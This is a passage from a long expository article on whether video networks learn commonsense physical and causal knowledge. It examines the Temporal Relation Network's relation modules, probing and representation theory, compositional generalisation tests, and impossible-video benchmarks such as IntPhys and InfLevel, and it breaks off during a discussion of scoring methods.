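# Commonsense physical and causal knowledge in video networks, and how to read it from their internal modules

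## What it would mean for a video network to hold common sense

Video networks are computer programs that learn from large collections of clips. Some name the action in a clip, some fill in parts that engineers have hidden, and some produce new footage. Nobody writes the rules of the everyday world into them. But a program that must fill in the end of a clip in which a hand lets go of a cup will make smaller errors if something inside it tracks whether anything holds the cup up. Some researchers say that video networks learn such regularities through training. In 2018 the claim was about the Temporal Relation Network, which names actions, and researchers now test it on much larger systems. The phrase "has learned common sense" covers at least four claims, which need different evidence.

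### Common sense, physical law and causes

People can tell at a glance how things will fall, slide or crash, and they need no training in physics to do it. Psychologists call the ability intuitive physics, and the entry on it in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science treats it as a major part of common sense. Commonsense physical knowledge is the set of expectations behind the ability. Four of them come up constantly in work on video networks, and *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025) defines them in terms that come from research on infants:

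- Support: an object on a platform is stable, and falls once it is off the platform.
- Solidity: two objects cannot overlap or pass through each other.
- Permanence: objects do not appear from nowhere or vanish, and they go on existing behind a screen.
- Continuity: an object follows a connected path and does not jump across space or time.

A single filmed event can break more than one of these. If a ball rolls towards a barrier and then appears behind it, the ball may have gone through the barrier or jumped past it. *GRASP* (2023), a set of tests for networks that handle video and language together, counts such a scene under both solidity and continuity. *Intuitive physics learning in a deep-learning model inspired by developmental psychology* uses a stricter principle than permanence, "object persistence", which holds that objects last and keep their properties. In its example, a rigid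 plank falls on an object and ends up flat on the floor. The object may have vanished, or shrunk while the plank hid it, and either would break the principle.

Researchers still disagree about how infants acquire these expectations. According to *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (2026), the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget proposed in 1954 that object permanence develops gradually through action. Others think some of it is innate. Most video networks take no actions, so if Piaget was right about infants, these networks would have to acquire object permanence some other way.

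Common sense is less precise than textbook physics. Mechanics predicts that a cup falling from a table 80 centimetres high will reach the floor in about 0.4 seconds, while common sense predicts only that it will fall, and soon. Common sense also has exceptions that people don't bother to state, such as that a helium balloon stays up without a shelf, and it is sometimes wrong. When asked to draw the path of a ball as it leaves a spiral tube, many people, including physics students, continue the curve, although the ball goes straight. Anyone who tests a network therefore has to say whether they are comparing it with physics or with human expectations, since a network that reproduced human expectations faithfully would fail some physics problems.

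X is causally related to Y if and only if an intervention that changes X will change Y, according to the entry *Causal Learning* in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. The companion entry, *Causal Reasoning*, gives an example: if I see the lights on, I infer that someone is home, but if I switch them on myself, I don't. Video contains many correlations like this. A cup at rest usually touches its own shadow and a cup in mid-air usually does not, so a gap between cup and shadow is a good sign that the cup is about to drop. Putting a tray under the cup would hold it up, but moving the lamp to close the gap would not. Waldmann and Hagmayer (2005), in *Seeing Versus Doing*, count the ability to predict the results of possible actions from observation alone among the hallmarks of true causal reasoning. Someone who has only learned which sights go together lacks this ability.

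### What a network computes

A video reaches the network as a series of still images, called frames. Each frame is a grid of pixels, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue. Most networks receive only a sample of the frames, perhaps sixteen from a clip of a few seconds.

A layer is one stage of calculation. It typically multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple non-linear function to the next layer. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every clip. The numbers a layer computes for a particular clip are its activations. These change from clip to clip, so any information the network has about a particular cup on a particular table must be in them.

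Researchers use the word "feature" in two ways. It can mean a property of the scene that the network picks up. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an essay on interpreting networks, gives fur, scales and feathers as examples for a program that sorts photographs of animals from photographs of objects. The word can also mean the list of activations that stands for a patch, a frame or a whole clip. Video engineers mostly use this second sense, and describe a video encoder as a network that turns a clip into features.

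Attention is an operation that moves information between different parts of a clip. The network first cuts the clip into small blocks, each a few pixels wide and a frame or two long, and turns every block into a list of numbers called a token. From each token i an attention layer computes three further lists: a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. It compares the query of one token with the keys of all the others, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted sum of the values:

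aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √d)

outputᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ

Here d is the length of a key. Attention lets the block that shows the underside of the cup take in numbers from the block that shows the table edge, or from a block several frames back. A large weight aᵢⱼ shows where numbers came from, but not what they represented.

A transformer is a network built mainly from attention layers, each followed by a small network that processes every token separately. This pair repeats, often dozens of times. Most large video networks today are transformers of some kind.

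### Three ways to train on video

All three kinds of training reduce the network's error in the same way, but they use different targets. The weights start out random. The network produces an output, a formula called the loss measures how far that output is from the target, and the training program shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss.

An action classifier learns from clips that people have labeled with phrases such as "dropping something". The network assigns a probability to every phrase on the list, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right one. The network can reduce this loss by using any cue that separates the labels. If a hand opens in every "dropping something" clip but not in the others, the network can pick the right label from the hand alone and ignore the object being dropped. Researchers call such a cue a shortcut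 because it lets the network predict the right answer in the dataset without learning the rule that the test is meant to measure.

A video network can be trained without labels by hiding part of each clip and having the network predict it from the rest. VideoMAE reconstructs the hidden pixels. V-JEPA instead predicts the features that a second, slowly updated copy of its encoder computes for the hidden region, so it doesn't have to predict details such as the exact pattern of leaves on a tree. With either method, hiding the part of a clip where a cup falls can encourage the network to represent whether the cup is supported, but only to the extent that the training clips contain falling objects.

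A video generator usually learns to remove noise. During training, engineers mix random noise into real clips, in amounts from slight to total, and the network estimates the added noise. To make a new clip, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little of the estimated noise at each step until footage remains. Many generators do this on a latent, a compressed form of the video, and a separate network turns the finished latent back into pixels. The training loss covers everything visible, so a cup that hovers for half a second may add less to the loss than a badly drawn background.

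### Four claims about a falling cup

Suppose a clip shows a hand pushing a cup past the edge of a table. "The network has learned that an unsupported cup falls" might mean that its output differs between a clip in which the cup drops and one in which it hangs in the air. It might also mean that the network's activations contain information about whether anything supports the cup, that the network uses this information to produce its output, or that the ability extends to cups, rooms and camera angles unlike those in training.

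One can test the claim about output without looking inside the network. A classifier outputs label probabilities, and a network that predicts hidden parts outputs a prediction, whose error should be larger when the cup hovers. The evidence is a score over many minimal pairs, which are nearly identical videos that require opposite answers. If the task is to pick the impossible member of each pair, guessing scores 50%. A single frame of a cup in mid-air can't show whether the cup is hovering or falling, so the tests in *GRASP* require the whole history of a video. Even a high score doesn't show why the network chose correctly. Hovering cups keep still, so a network that reacted to things keeping still in the upper half of the picture would also get these pairs right. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a similar shortcut that people use for block towers, "If it's tall, it'll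 fall", which is quick, takes little effort and is often correct.

Researchers can test for information inside the network with a probe, a small classifier trained on the frozen network's activations to predict a chosen quantity, here "supported" or "unsupported". If the probe beats chance on clips it has not seen, the quantity is decodable. The clips should stop before the cup starts to move, or the probe may just detect downward motion. A more serious problem is that the pixels already contain the answer, since a person can see it in them. Decoding it some layers later shows that the network has kept it, and perhaps that it has put it in a form that is easier to read.

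To show that a network uses information, a researcher has to change the activations while the network runs and observe the effects downstream. Suppose an edit removes the information about whether a cup is supported but leaves its colour, shape and position alone. If the network was relying on that information, its prediction of a fall should weaken. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, adds that performance has to get worse in an expected way. For example, if an edit erases whether the subject is singular from a language network choosing between "is" and "are", the odds should move towards even. If the network switches to "was" instead, the edit has damaged something else. Similarly, the edit to the cup should leave the network undecided between falling and staying. If the cup turns green or dissolves into static,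 the result is not evidence that the network was using the information about support.

The last claim is about reach, and it can attach to any of the others, since a score, a probe or an edit may each work on familiar clips and fail on strange ones. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, explains the worry with a multiplication table, which gives every product from 1×1 to 12×12 but not 13×12. A video network with billions of weights could in principle store a great many falls in the same way. To test for this, researchers can film something training is unlikely to have contained, such as a cup of an odd shape on a stack of sponges, or carry out a scene intervention and pull the table away. However, training collections are so large that nobody can be sure what they contain. Approximate matching also makes success on new clips harder to interpret, because a system that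 files them under the most similar old ones will cope with modest novelty. Yetman replies that the categories it files them under would themselves count as learned representations. That seems right, but we would still need to know what the categories represent, since "cup past an edge" is narrower than "cup without support".

### Information and representation

In machine learning, people often call any set of activations a representation. Neuroscientists are not much stricter. According to *What are we talking about?*, an article on the term, some use it when a neuron's response merely correlates with a stimulus, while others reserve it for a full model of the world that the brain can run without any input. Philosophers of cognitive science require more before they call something a representation, and their reasons explain why decoding something from a network is not enough to show that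 the network represents it.

Information is cheap. Its usual measure is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

Z is the property, h stands for the activations, and H is entropy, the average surprise at learning a value. If the cup has support in half of the clips, H(Z) is one bit. Activations carry the whole bit if they show for certain whether the cup has support, and none of it if they are unrelated to support. But activations carry information about a vast number of things, quite possibly including the make of the camera, so carrying information about a property is not enough to represent it. Yetman gives the example of a street map of Toronto. The map carries information about the ink that the printer had in stock, but nobody would say that it represents the ink, because no one who navigates by it does anything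 that depends on the ink. The use must also draw on the content. A map can be used to mop up spilled milk, but that use doesn't depend on what the map shows.

An account of representation must also explain error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) describes how the philosopher Fred Dretske used "indicates" for the strict carrying of information. If one state indicates another, the other obtains, so indication can't be false, although representations can. In the encyclopedia's example, Joan sees a small fox and believes that there is a cat. If her state means whatever causes it, it means "a cat or a small fox", and she has made no mistake. To account for the mistake, Dretske proposed that a representation has the function of indicating something and can fail to do so. Training is a plausible source of such functions in a network, but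 an awkward one here, because V-JEPA was trained to predict hidden features, not to judge support.

Harding combines these ideas in three criteria. A pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, if the system uses that information to perform its task, and if the activations can, at least in principle, misrepresent the property. She offers these criteria as building blocks for a theory and does not claim that they are strictly necessary. Yetman drops the criterion about error because he thinks correctness and success are too loosely connected for error to explain anything. A map that is right only about the highways will serve a driver who stays on them, while a good map held upside down will mislead its owner every time. He instead requires the state to play a causal role in behaviour that holds up under small changes of circumstance.

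The criterion is worth keeping when reading a video network. Suppose a network is shown a clip of a cup on a very clean glass shelf and predicts that the cup will fall. Its activations may represent support incorrectly, or they may represent only whether something opaque is under the cup, and do so correctly. Harding's test for error is to edit the activations to the true value, "supported", and see whether the prediction improves, but it might improve in both cases. A longer clip could help to separate them. If the cup stays put for several seconds and the activations then shift to "supported" while the glass remains invisible, they track support more closely than they track opaque surfaces. They might instead be tracking stillness, which would take another pair of clips to rule out.

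## Relation modules in an action classifier and what was read from them

The Temporal Relation Network (TRN) is an action classifier whose last stage compares frames in the order they occur. Zhou, Andonian and colleagues (2018) built it and tested it on several collections of clips, the most important of which shows people handling everyday objects. In *Temporal Relational Reasoning in Videos*, they reported that it learned "visual common sense knowledge", based on inspecting its relation modules, the parts that compare the frames. The TRN is old and small by current standards, but it is unusually easy to inspect.

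### From pairs of objects to ordered frames

The TRN adapts the relation network, a design for answering questions about still pictures, such as whether any rubber object is the same size as the yellow metal cylinder. Santoro, Raposo and colleagues (2017), in *A simple neural network module for relational reasoning*, wrote it as

RN(O) = f( Σᵢ,ⱼ g(oᵢ, oⱼ) )

O is a set of objects, and each o is a list of numbers describing one of them. The small network g takes two objects and returns another list of numbers, which Santoro and colleagues call a "relation". The same g handles every pair, so it doesn't have to learn "same size as" again for each combination of objects. A second network, f, turns the sum of the relations into an answer. Since the sum includes every pair in both orders, how the objects are listed doesn't affect the answer. On CLEVR, a collection of questions about computer-drawn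 spheres, cubes and cylinders, the relation network answered 95.5% correctly, compared with 92.6% for people and 68.5% for the best network when CLEVR was released.

"Object" and "relation" are loose terms. When the input was a picture, the program divided the image network's output into a grid and treated every cell as an object, tagged with its position. A cell might contain half a sphere or a patch of background. "Relation" means whatever g returns, which is learned in training, and the formula doesn't require it to match a relation a person would name.

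In the TRN, frames take the place of objects. An image network first turns each sampled frame i into a list of features, xᵢ. The module for pairs then computes

T₂(V) = h( Σ g(xᵢ, xⱼ) ), summed over i < j

where V is the video, and i < j means that the earlier frame always comes first. The program joins the two lists end to end before passing them to g, so some of the weights in g apply only to the earlier frame and others only to the later one. That is how the module can respond differently to a hand moving towards a book and a hand moving away from it. The module for triples has the same form:

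T₃(V) = h′( Σ g′(xᵢ, xⱼ, xₖ) ), summed over i < j < k

The complete network adds up modules of every size:

MT_N(V) = T₂(V) + T₃(V) + … + T_N(V)

Each size has its own g and h. Zhou and colleagues stopped at N = 8, which makes seven modules, because larger sizes brought little improvement.

The image network was BN-Inception, pretrained to classify photographs. Its last stage before classification averages the features over the whole picture, so each frame reaches the relation modules as a single list of features, with no separate entries for the cup and the table. The cells in Santoro and colleagues' grid, by contrast, had positions. A TRN module compares a summary of one whole frame with a summary of another, and must compute anything about support from those summaries.

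The program samples a clip by dividing it into eight segments and taking one frame from each. Eight frames give 28 pairs, 56 triples, 70 sets of four, 56 of five, 28 of six, 8 of seven and 1 of eight, a total of 247 ordered sets, or tuples. Computing all of them for every training clip would be slow, so Zhou and colleagues used the full set of eight and three randomly chosen tuples of each smaller size. One pass over a training clip thus uses 19 of the 247 tuples. The image network, which takes the most computation, runs only once per frame.

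### A score that splits into parts

Zhou and colleagues describe each g as two layers of 256 units and each h as one layer with a unit for every class. A final layer of this kind is normally linear: it adds a constant to each weighted sum and skips the non-linear function. If h is linear, applying it to a sum gives the same result as applying the weights to each term and then adding. The score for class c is therefore

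s(c) = b(c) + Σ_τ w(c) · g(τ)

where τ runs over all the tuples the program evaluated, w(c) holds the 256 weights for class c in the module of the right size, and b(c) collects the constants. Every tuple makes its own contribution to the score, and the contributions add up exactly. The same is not true of Santoro and colleagues' network, because its f has three layers with non-linear steps between them, and what one pair adds there depends on the other pairs.

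To get probabilities, a classifier exponentiates the scores and rescales them to add up to one. The ratio between the probabilities of two classes then depends only on the difference between their scores:

log( p(c) / p(c′) ) = s(c) − s(c′)

This difference is also an exact sum over tuples, and it is usually more informative because a tuple that raises the scores of all classes equally does not affect the prediction.

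Suppose a network uses three frames from a clip in which a hand touches the lid of a jar and withdraws without removing it: the hand approaching, the hand on the lid, and the hand withdrawn. In this example, with invented numbers, the score for "pretending to open" minus the score for "opening" gets −0.4 from the pair of frames 1 and 2, +0.9 from frames 1 and 3, +0.2 from frames 2 and 3, and +0.8 from the triple. Without the constants, the total is 1.5. Since e^1.5 is about 4.5, the network gives "pretending to open" about 4.5 times the probability of "opening".

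Each frame's contribution is harder to determine because, with eight frames, each one belongs to 127 of the 247 tuples and shares the credit for every one of those tuples with other frames. One way to divide the credit is the Shapley value from cooperative game theory, which averages a frame's effect on the score over all the orders in which the frames could be added. If the score is a sum over tuples, and a tuple counts only when all its frames are present, the Shapley value splits each tuple's contribution equally among its frames. In the example, frame 3 gets 0.45 + 0.10 + 0.27 = 0.82, frame 1 gets 0.52 and frame 2 gets 0.17.

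*Play Fair* (2020) applied Shapley values to action classifiers of this general type. It used models that accept different numbers of frames, so frames could be left out. A network that needs a fixed number of frames requires a replacement for each one removed. *MoCKEFA* (2026) compares several replacement methods and describes "temporal freezing" as more intuitive and qualitatively better than the others. Intuitiveness is a risky standard for an explanation, though, because the network may have relied on a frame that no person would have picked.

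Even an exact sum shows only which frames raised the score. In the example, the last frame contributes most, as it would for a person who noticed that the lid was still on, but the numbers could be identical if g responded to the distance between hand and jar, or to an empty hand. The sum also doesn't show how the frame features were computed. They come from an image network with many layers, which Zhou and colleagues trained further together with the relation modules, and much of the processing that distinguishes an open jar from a closed one may happen in that network.

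### Labels with physics in them

Around 2017, many labeled video collections showed sports or other broad activities that were often recognizable from a single frame. For *The "something something" video database for learning and evaluating visual common sense* (2017), Goyal, Ebrahimi Kahou and colleagues instead gave crowd workers phrases with gaps in them, such as "Dropping [something] into [something]", and asked them to film themselves acting out the phrases with any objects they liked. The first release of the collection, Something-Something, had 108,499 clips from 1,133 workers. The clips average about four seconds and fall into 174 classes, one for each phrase.

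Goyal and colleagues wanted networks to learn physical common sense from this dataset, such as the intuitive grasp people have of gravity and object permanence. The labels already describe a good deal of physical behavior. One class is for putting an object on an edge "so it is not supported and falls down", and another is for failing to put one thing into another because it "does not fit". Other classes cover things that roll up a slope and back down, objects that fall "like a rock" or "like a feather or paper", and collisions after which both objects stop or both bounce away.

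They also knew that networks could "cheat", as they put it, by recognising the object in a single frame and guessing the action from the hand's position, the overall speed or camera shake. To make such shortcuts less useful, they grouped similar actions and encouraged workers to film several from the same group with the same object. Some groups include a fake version, such as "Pretending to open [something] without actually opening it". The hand moves in much the same way in the real and fake clips, so a network has to detect what happened to the object to tell them apart.

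The task was difficult for the networks of the time. A network that processes short stretches of video as three-dimensional blocks misclassified about 88.5% of the clips when choosing among all the classes. Guessing at random, with equal odds for each class, would have misclassified about 99.4%.

### How much frame order was worth

On the first version of Something-Something, the complete TRN reached 34.44% accuracy on validation clips, compared with 11.41% for the same image network given a single random frame. It reached 48.80% on the second version, which has about twice as many clips. A 2019 comparison lists the Temporal Shift Module, another action classifier, at 61.7% on the second version.

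Zhou and colleagues tested how much frame order contributed by comparing the TRN with a Temporal Segment Network, which averages the features of all frames and so produces the same output whatever their order. With two frames from each clip, the TRN scored 22.23% and the averaging network 16.72%. With seven, the TRN scored 31.01% and the averaging network only 18.48%. The TRN had made most of its gain by five frames, with a score of 30.39%.

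The two networks differ in more than order, however. The TRN also passes each combination of frames through two extra layers, which can respond to a conjunction of things in different frames, and an average can't do that as easily. If extra layers were the whole explanation, we would expect them to help on other videos too. The researchers ran the comparison on six collections, with eight frames per clip:

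| Collection | Origin of the clips | Averaging (%) | Relation modules (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCF101 | YouTube | 82.69 | 83.83 |
| Kinetics | YouTube | 63.34 | 63.18 |
| Moments | YouTube | 24.11 | 25.94 |
| Something-Something | crowd workers | 19.53 | 34.44 |
| Jester (hand gestures) | crowd workers | 85.41 | 95.31 |
| Charades (household activities) | crowd workers | 11.32 | 25.20 |

The relation modules made little difference on the YouTube clips. Zhou and colleagues suggest that such clips, cut roughly at random from longer videos, often start and end in the middle of an activity, whereas crowd workers film one action from beginning to end. A network could therefore do well on an older benchmark such as UCF101 without using the order of events. Jester is an in-between case, because some of its gestures would need a different label if the clip ran backwards, yet the averaging network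 still got 85.41%.

### Five inspections

The TRN's accuracy supports the claim about output, that the network assigns different labels to clips that differ in what happened. The other three claims about the falling cup concerned information in the activations, use of that information, and reach. Zhou and colleagues analyzed their networks in five other ways, each bearing on a different part of this list.

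In the strongest experiment, the researchers trained a second set of TRNs with the frames in random order inside the relation modules. Accuracy was much lower than with ordered frames on Something-Something, but no different on UCF101. Both sets had the same architecture, so the extra layers cannot account for the gap on Something-Something. Researchers still use frame shuffling as a control on modern video encoders.

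Roughly as one would expect, shuffling reduced performance most on classes with a large movement in one direction, such as "Moving something down". Performance fell little on fairly static classes, and a few improved slightly. This is good evidence that the TRN uses temporal order, but it comes from comparing two separately trained networks, not from editing the activations of one. Order is also relevant to almost everything in a clip, so removing it doesn't show which regularity depended on it.

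One of the classes that did slightly better with shuffled frames is putting something that can't roll onto a slope, where it stays put. This label is among the most physical in the collection, since it involves the object's shape, the slope and perhaps friction. Zhou and colleagues suggest that for such a class it may be enough to learn which frames occur together. If so, a network can get a label about physics right by recognising, for example, a book and a ramp.

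The researchers also looked for the frames that best represented an action. They took evenly spaced frames from a clip, combined them at random into tuples and ranked the tuples by how strongly the modules responded. In one example, a hand approaches a book. The top prediction from a single frame is "unfolding something", and using two frames changes little. The three-frame module shifts the prediction to the correct "pretending" class, and a fourth frame, which shows the hand moving up and the book unchanged, increases the confidence of that prediction.

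Because the score is a sum, a high-ranking tuple did push the prediction towards that class. The ranking is therefore evidence of which frames the network used, but not of what it detected in them. The claim that the module detected that the action had no effect on the book is the researchers' interpretation of those frames. The module could instead have responded to a low-level cue, such as an empty hand going up. When there are many tuples, the top one may also contribute only a small part of the total. The researchers also chose which few examples to print.

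They then used the top-ranked frames to align videos. They took four clips of the same action, marked five representative frames in each, and sped up or slowed down the footage between them so that all four clips reached the marked frames together. The stages of the action match in the printed examples, which suggests that the network's responses carry information about how far an action has progressed, and that this information is similar across clips. The evidence would be more convincing with a measurement, such as the average error in seconds against stages marked by people. A hand closing around an object at about the same point in every clip would be enough to produce a good alignment.

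The fourth inspection mapped clips from the 15 most frequent classes using t-SNE, a method that arranges long lists of numbers as points on a flat map and tries to keep similar lists close together. The classes separated better with features from the two-frame and five-frame modules than with single-frame features, and "Tearing something into two pieces" ended up next to "Tearing something just a little bit". This supports the claim about information, but the information is about the labels. Training pushes a classifier's late features apart by class, so some separation was expected. The two tearing classes may be neighbours because workers who filmed both were encouraged to use the same object, so the clips probably look alike in ways unrelated to tearing.

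Early recognition, the last of the five, is the closest to prediction. The network receives only the beginning of each clip and has to label the whole clip. With the first quarter of a Something-Something clip, the TRN scored 11.14% and the single-frame baseline 9.08%. With the first half, the scores were 19.10% and 10.10%, and with the full clip 33.01% and 11.41%. On Jester, the TRN scored 34.23%, 78.42% and 93.70% with the same portions of each clip.

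Given the first quarter of each video, the TRN had an advantage of about two percentage points. Its advantage was much larger at the halfway mark, but by then the action is often well under way, and naming an action in progress is easier than foreseeing its result. These results bear on the claim about output. A better test would use two of the classes, pushing something so that it falls off the table and pushing it so that it almost falls off. Telling these apart in clips that end before the object reaches the edge would be evidence that a network anticipates falls. The researchers give one accuracy for all classes together, which doesn't show how the TRN did on such cases.

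### Did the modules discover common sense?

Zhou and colleagues conclude that TRN modules "discover visual common sense knowledge in videos", but "discover" is hard to defend. Crowd workers had acted out the fact that a thing on an edge may lack support and fall, and the training labels identified the clips that showed this. The network still had to learn what such clips look like. That is a real achievement, since the pixels vary enormously from one living room to the next, but it is different from working out that unsupported things fall.

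A classifier is also normally shown the cup falling and only has to label the clip, so it never has to predict the fall. All its training clips were filmed under normal gravity, and none of the 174 labels describes a hovering cup. Given a clip of one, the TRN would have to output a label such as "holding" or "showing", and we would learn little about what it had predicted.

The other difficulty is that none of the inspections isolates a physical rule. That would require pairs of videos that differ only in whether an object is supported, and then an edit to the network's activations. The TRN would be convenient to edit because each g returns only 256 numbers, and the weights in h give each number's direct effect on every class score. Zhou and colleagues did not edit any activations, so they can conclude that certain frames mattered, but not that information about support did.

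The frame-order results are solid. Averaging or shuffling the frames removes much of the accuracy on Something-Something. For example, no single frame can show that someone pretended to open a jar, because one has to compare the lid before and after the hand came near. A network that classifies such faked actions correctly has learned something about how hands and objects change together over time, which is a fair part of what people mean by common sense about handling things. Learning this from labels need not disqualify it as common sense, since children also learn plenty from being told.

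I would accept that defence for the narrow claim that the TRN learned visual patterns that extend over several frames and depend on their order. Whether those patterns amount to knowledge about objects in general depends on how well they generalise to different objects.

### The same actions with other objects

Something-Something's original split puts all of a worker's videos in either the training set or the test set. It doesn't separate combinations of action and object this way, so a network may train on many people dropping pens and then be tested on a new person dropping a pen. *Something-Else* (Materzynska, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) split the second version of the dataset by these combinations. It divided the common objects into groups A and B and the actions into groups 1 and 2. The networks trained on actions 1 with objects A and actions 2 with objects B, and were tested on the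 swapped pairings, so each test object was familiar but not in that action.

Materzynska and colleagues' main example was I3D, a network that extends image filters into the time dimension. When they mixed the same clips and divided them at random, I3D got 61.7% right. With the swapped pairings, it got 46.8% right after training on the same number of clips. It once labeled a clip of someone taking something out of something as "Poking a hole into [something soft]". They attribute such errors to the network relying too much on what objects look like.

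The 15-point drop is serious, but I3D kept about three quarters of its accuracy, so it cannot have been relying only on memorised combinations of verb and object. It did worse on a harsher version of the test, in which the researchers trained it on 6,560 clips where the object was a box and tested it on the roughly 170,000 others. Its accuracy there was 14.7%.

The Spatial-Temporal Interaction Network (STIN), built for comparison, receives no pixels. Its only input is the position, height and width of a rectangle around each hand and object in each frame. With rectangles drawn by people, it scored 54.0% on the random division and 47.1% on the swapped pairings, a drop of 6.9 points, which is less than half of I3D's. Marking which rectangles were hands raised the score on the swapped pairings to 51.3%. This version scored 28.5% in the test with boxes, nearly twice as much as I3D. It was weak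 on actions such as poking and tearing, which change the object itself more than its location.

Part of STIN's advantage came from the rectangles that human annotators drew. When a detection program had to find the hands and objects instead, accuracy on the swapped pairings fell to 34.1%, or 36.7% with the hands marked, well below I3D. Finding the object is evidently a large part of the problem.

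The TRN was not included in the swapped test, so how far its patterns generalize can only be inferred. On the original division, Materzynska and colleagues list the TRN at 48.8% and the version of STIN with marked hands and human-drawn rectangles at 48.4%. The two may have been right about different clips. Still, STIN nearly matched the TRN's overall accuracy using moving rectangles, without any information about whether an object was paper, glass or sponge. The TRN's overall score is therefore poor evidence that it had learned about materials, or about why one object can support another.

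Later work kept the idea of separating movement from appearance. *Modelling Spatio-Temporal Interactions For Compositional Action Recognition* (2023) feeds a transformer the coordinates of hands and objects, adds information about motion in the whole video, and reports the best results to date on Something-Else. Engineers build into these systems the assumption that objects are separate things whose positions matter more than their looks. The improvement shows that this assumption helps a classifier handle new pairings of actions and objects, but not that a network would learn it through training.

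## Impossible videos and the surprise of a predicting network

An action classifier has to pick one of its labels for every clip, so it can't show that a hovering cup was unexpected. Infants can't report their expectations either, so psychologists use a method called violation of expectation. They show an infant two similar scenes, one of them impossible, and measure the reaction, usually by how long the infant looks. For example, a ball rolls behind a screen and comes out on the other side in one scene, but never comes out in the other. If infants look longer at the second scene, they probably expected the ball to go on existing.

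Infants pass such tests in a rough order. As summarized in *IntPhys 2019* (Riochet, Ynocente Castro and colleagues, 2018), they can track hidden objects and expect continuous paths at two to four months, grasp support at about six months, and grasp gravity and inertia between eight and ten months. But an infant may also look longer at a scene because it is brighter or has more movement. Experimenters reduce this risk by matching the scenes closely and by repeating ordinary events beforehand until the novelty wears off. Tests for video networks face the same problem, but their designers can use a computer to draw both scenes and match them almost exactly.

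### Four designs and the shortcuts they remove

Riochet and colleagues built IntPhys to test whether a network expects objects to persist, keep their shape and follow continuous paths. The network has to give each clip a plausibility score, which should be lower for impossible events. The clips come in sets of four. In a set that tests permanence, each clip opens with one or two objects, a screen rises to hide them and drops again, and the clip ends with one or two objects. Each opening is joined to each ending, so two clips are possible (the number of objects stays the same) and two are impossible (one object becomes two, or two become one).

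The possible clips and the impossible clips contain exactly the same frames, pixel for pixel. Call the openings A₁ and A₂ and the endings B₁ and B₂, and suppose that a network scores each frame separately and adds up the results. F is the total for a stretch of video. Then

score(A₁B₁) + score(A₂B₂) = F(A₁) + F(A₂) + F(B₁) + F(B₂) = score(A₁B₂) + score(A₂B₁)

The two sides are equal for any F, so averaging over frames fails here, although it nearly matched the TRN on YouTube clips. To break the tie, a network has to combine information from before the screen with information from after it.

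One could still pass many of these sets by comparing the first frame with the last. Some IntPhys clips therefore contain two violations that undo each other, such as an object vanishing behind one screen and reappearing after the next. People had trouble with these clips, and the researchers suspect that their volunteers compared the number of objects at the start and the end, and so missed the disappearance in the middle. On continuity clips where the violation happened out of sight, people made errors 47% of the time, which is close to guessing. A network could thus beat people on part of IntPhys, because answers are scored against physics and people miss some violations.

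Riochet and colleagues also trained their own networks, using only possible events. When the networks predicted future pixels, the objects did not move convincingly, so the researchers had them predict the objects' outlines. On permanence, the better of the two designs made errors on 7% of sets when the violation was in plain view and 52% when the screen hid it. It had evidently learned that objects in view do not disappear, but it had no usable memory of objects behind a screen. Few others took up the test at first, and *Benchmarks for Physical Reasoning AI* (2023), a review, counted only two proposed solutions in the literature.

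A network might do well on IntPhys because of some peculiarity of computer-generated scenes. InfLevel, which Weihs and colleagues published in 2022, uses real footage. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, by Quentin Garrido and colleagues at Meta, describes the videos in each InfLevel pair as differing only in the lighting and the event under test. For gravity and solidity, an introductory clip shows the props. It might show, for example, that a cup has no bottom, which the main clip hides. Whether an object could fall through the cup depends on what the introduction showed, so a network has to remember the introduction to judge the main clip.

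By 2025 V-JEPA had nearly solved the original IntPhys, so Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025) made a harder version, *IntPhys 2*, with realistic lighting, cluttered backgrounds and, in many scenes, a moving camera. Each scene again has two possible clips and two impossible ones. In one scene, a silver ball rolls down a path that may or may not have a brick obstacle on it. The ball should hit the obstacle and change course if it is there, and carry on otherwise. Each outcome is right either with the obstacle or without it, but not both, so always assigning higher surprise to one outcome does not improve a network's score. A drawback of the realism is that the clips no longer match pixel for pixel, because clouds drift and video compression adds noise.

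IntPhys 2 has a main set of 1,012 clips in 253 scenes and another 344 clips whose answers the researchers have not released. The second group is a check against leaks, because a network that has trained on the public clips should do noticeably worse on the others.

Multimodal language models, which take in video and answer in text, can also take shortcuts. They can sometimes answer a question from its wording or from a single frame. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, recommends checking for this by running the model on the text alone, on a single frame and on shuffled frames. Minimal Video Pairs, by Krojer and colleagues (2025), guards against shortcuts by asking each question about a minimal pair of videos with different correct answers. The model gets credit only if it is right about both, because an answer based on the wording, or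 on anything the two videos share, must be wrong for one of them.

Minimal Video Pairs overlaps with the other tests. In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026) selected the 4,943 pairs that test whether an event is physically plausible. By their count, 2,729 of these come from InfLevel, 2,042 from GRASP and 172 from IntPhys. Good results on InfLevel and on this part of Minimal Video Pairs are therefore only partly independent.

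### Scores and chance levels

Researchers grade these tests in several ways, and a score of 45% can be poor under one and impressive under another. Suppose that a network gives the two possible clips of a scene plausibility scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and gives their impossible partners 0.7 and 0.2. If it calls everything above 0.5 possible, the four common scores come out as follows:

| Score | What counts as correct | Chance | In the example |
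|---|---|---|---|
| Per-clip accuracy | The clip gets the right label | 50% | 3 of 4 |
| Pairwise accuracy | The possible clip outscores its partner | 50% | 2 of 2 |
| Scene-level accuracy | Both possible clips outscore both impossible ones | 16.7% | 0 of 1 |
| Pair consistency | Both clips of a pair get the right label | 25% | 1 of 2 |

The first two chance levels are those of a coin toss, given that half of the clips are possible. For scene-level accuracy, Punzo and colleagues use the rule

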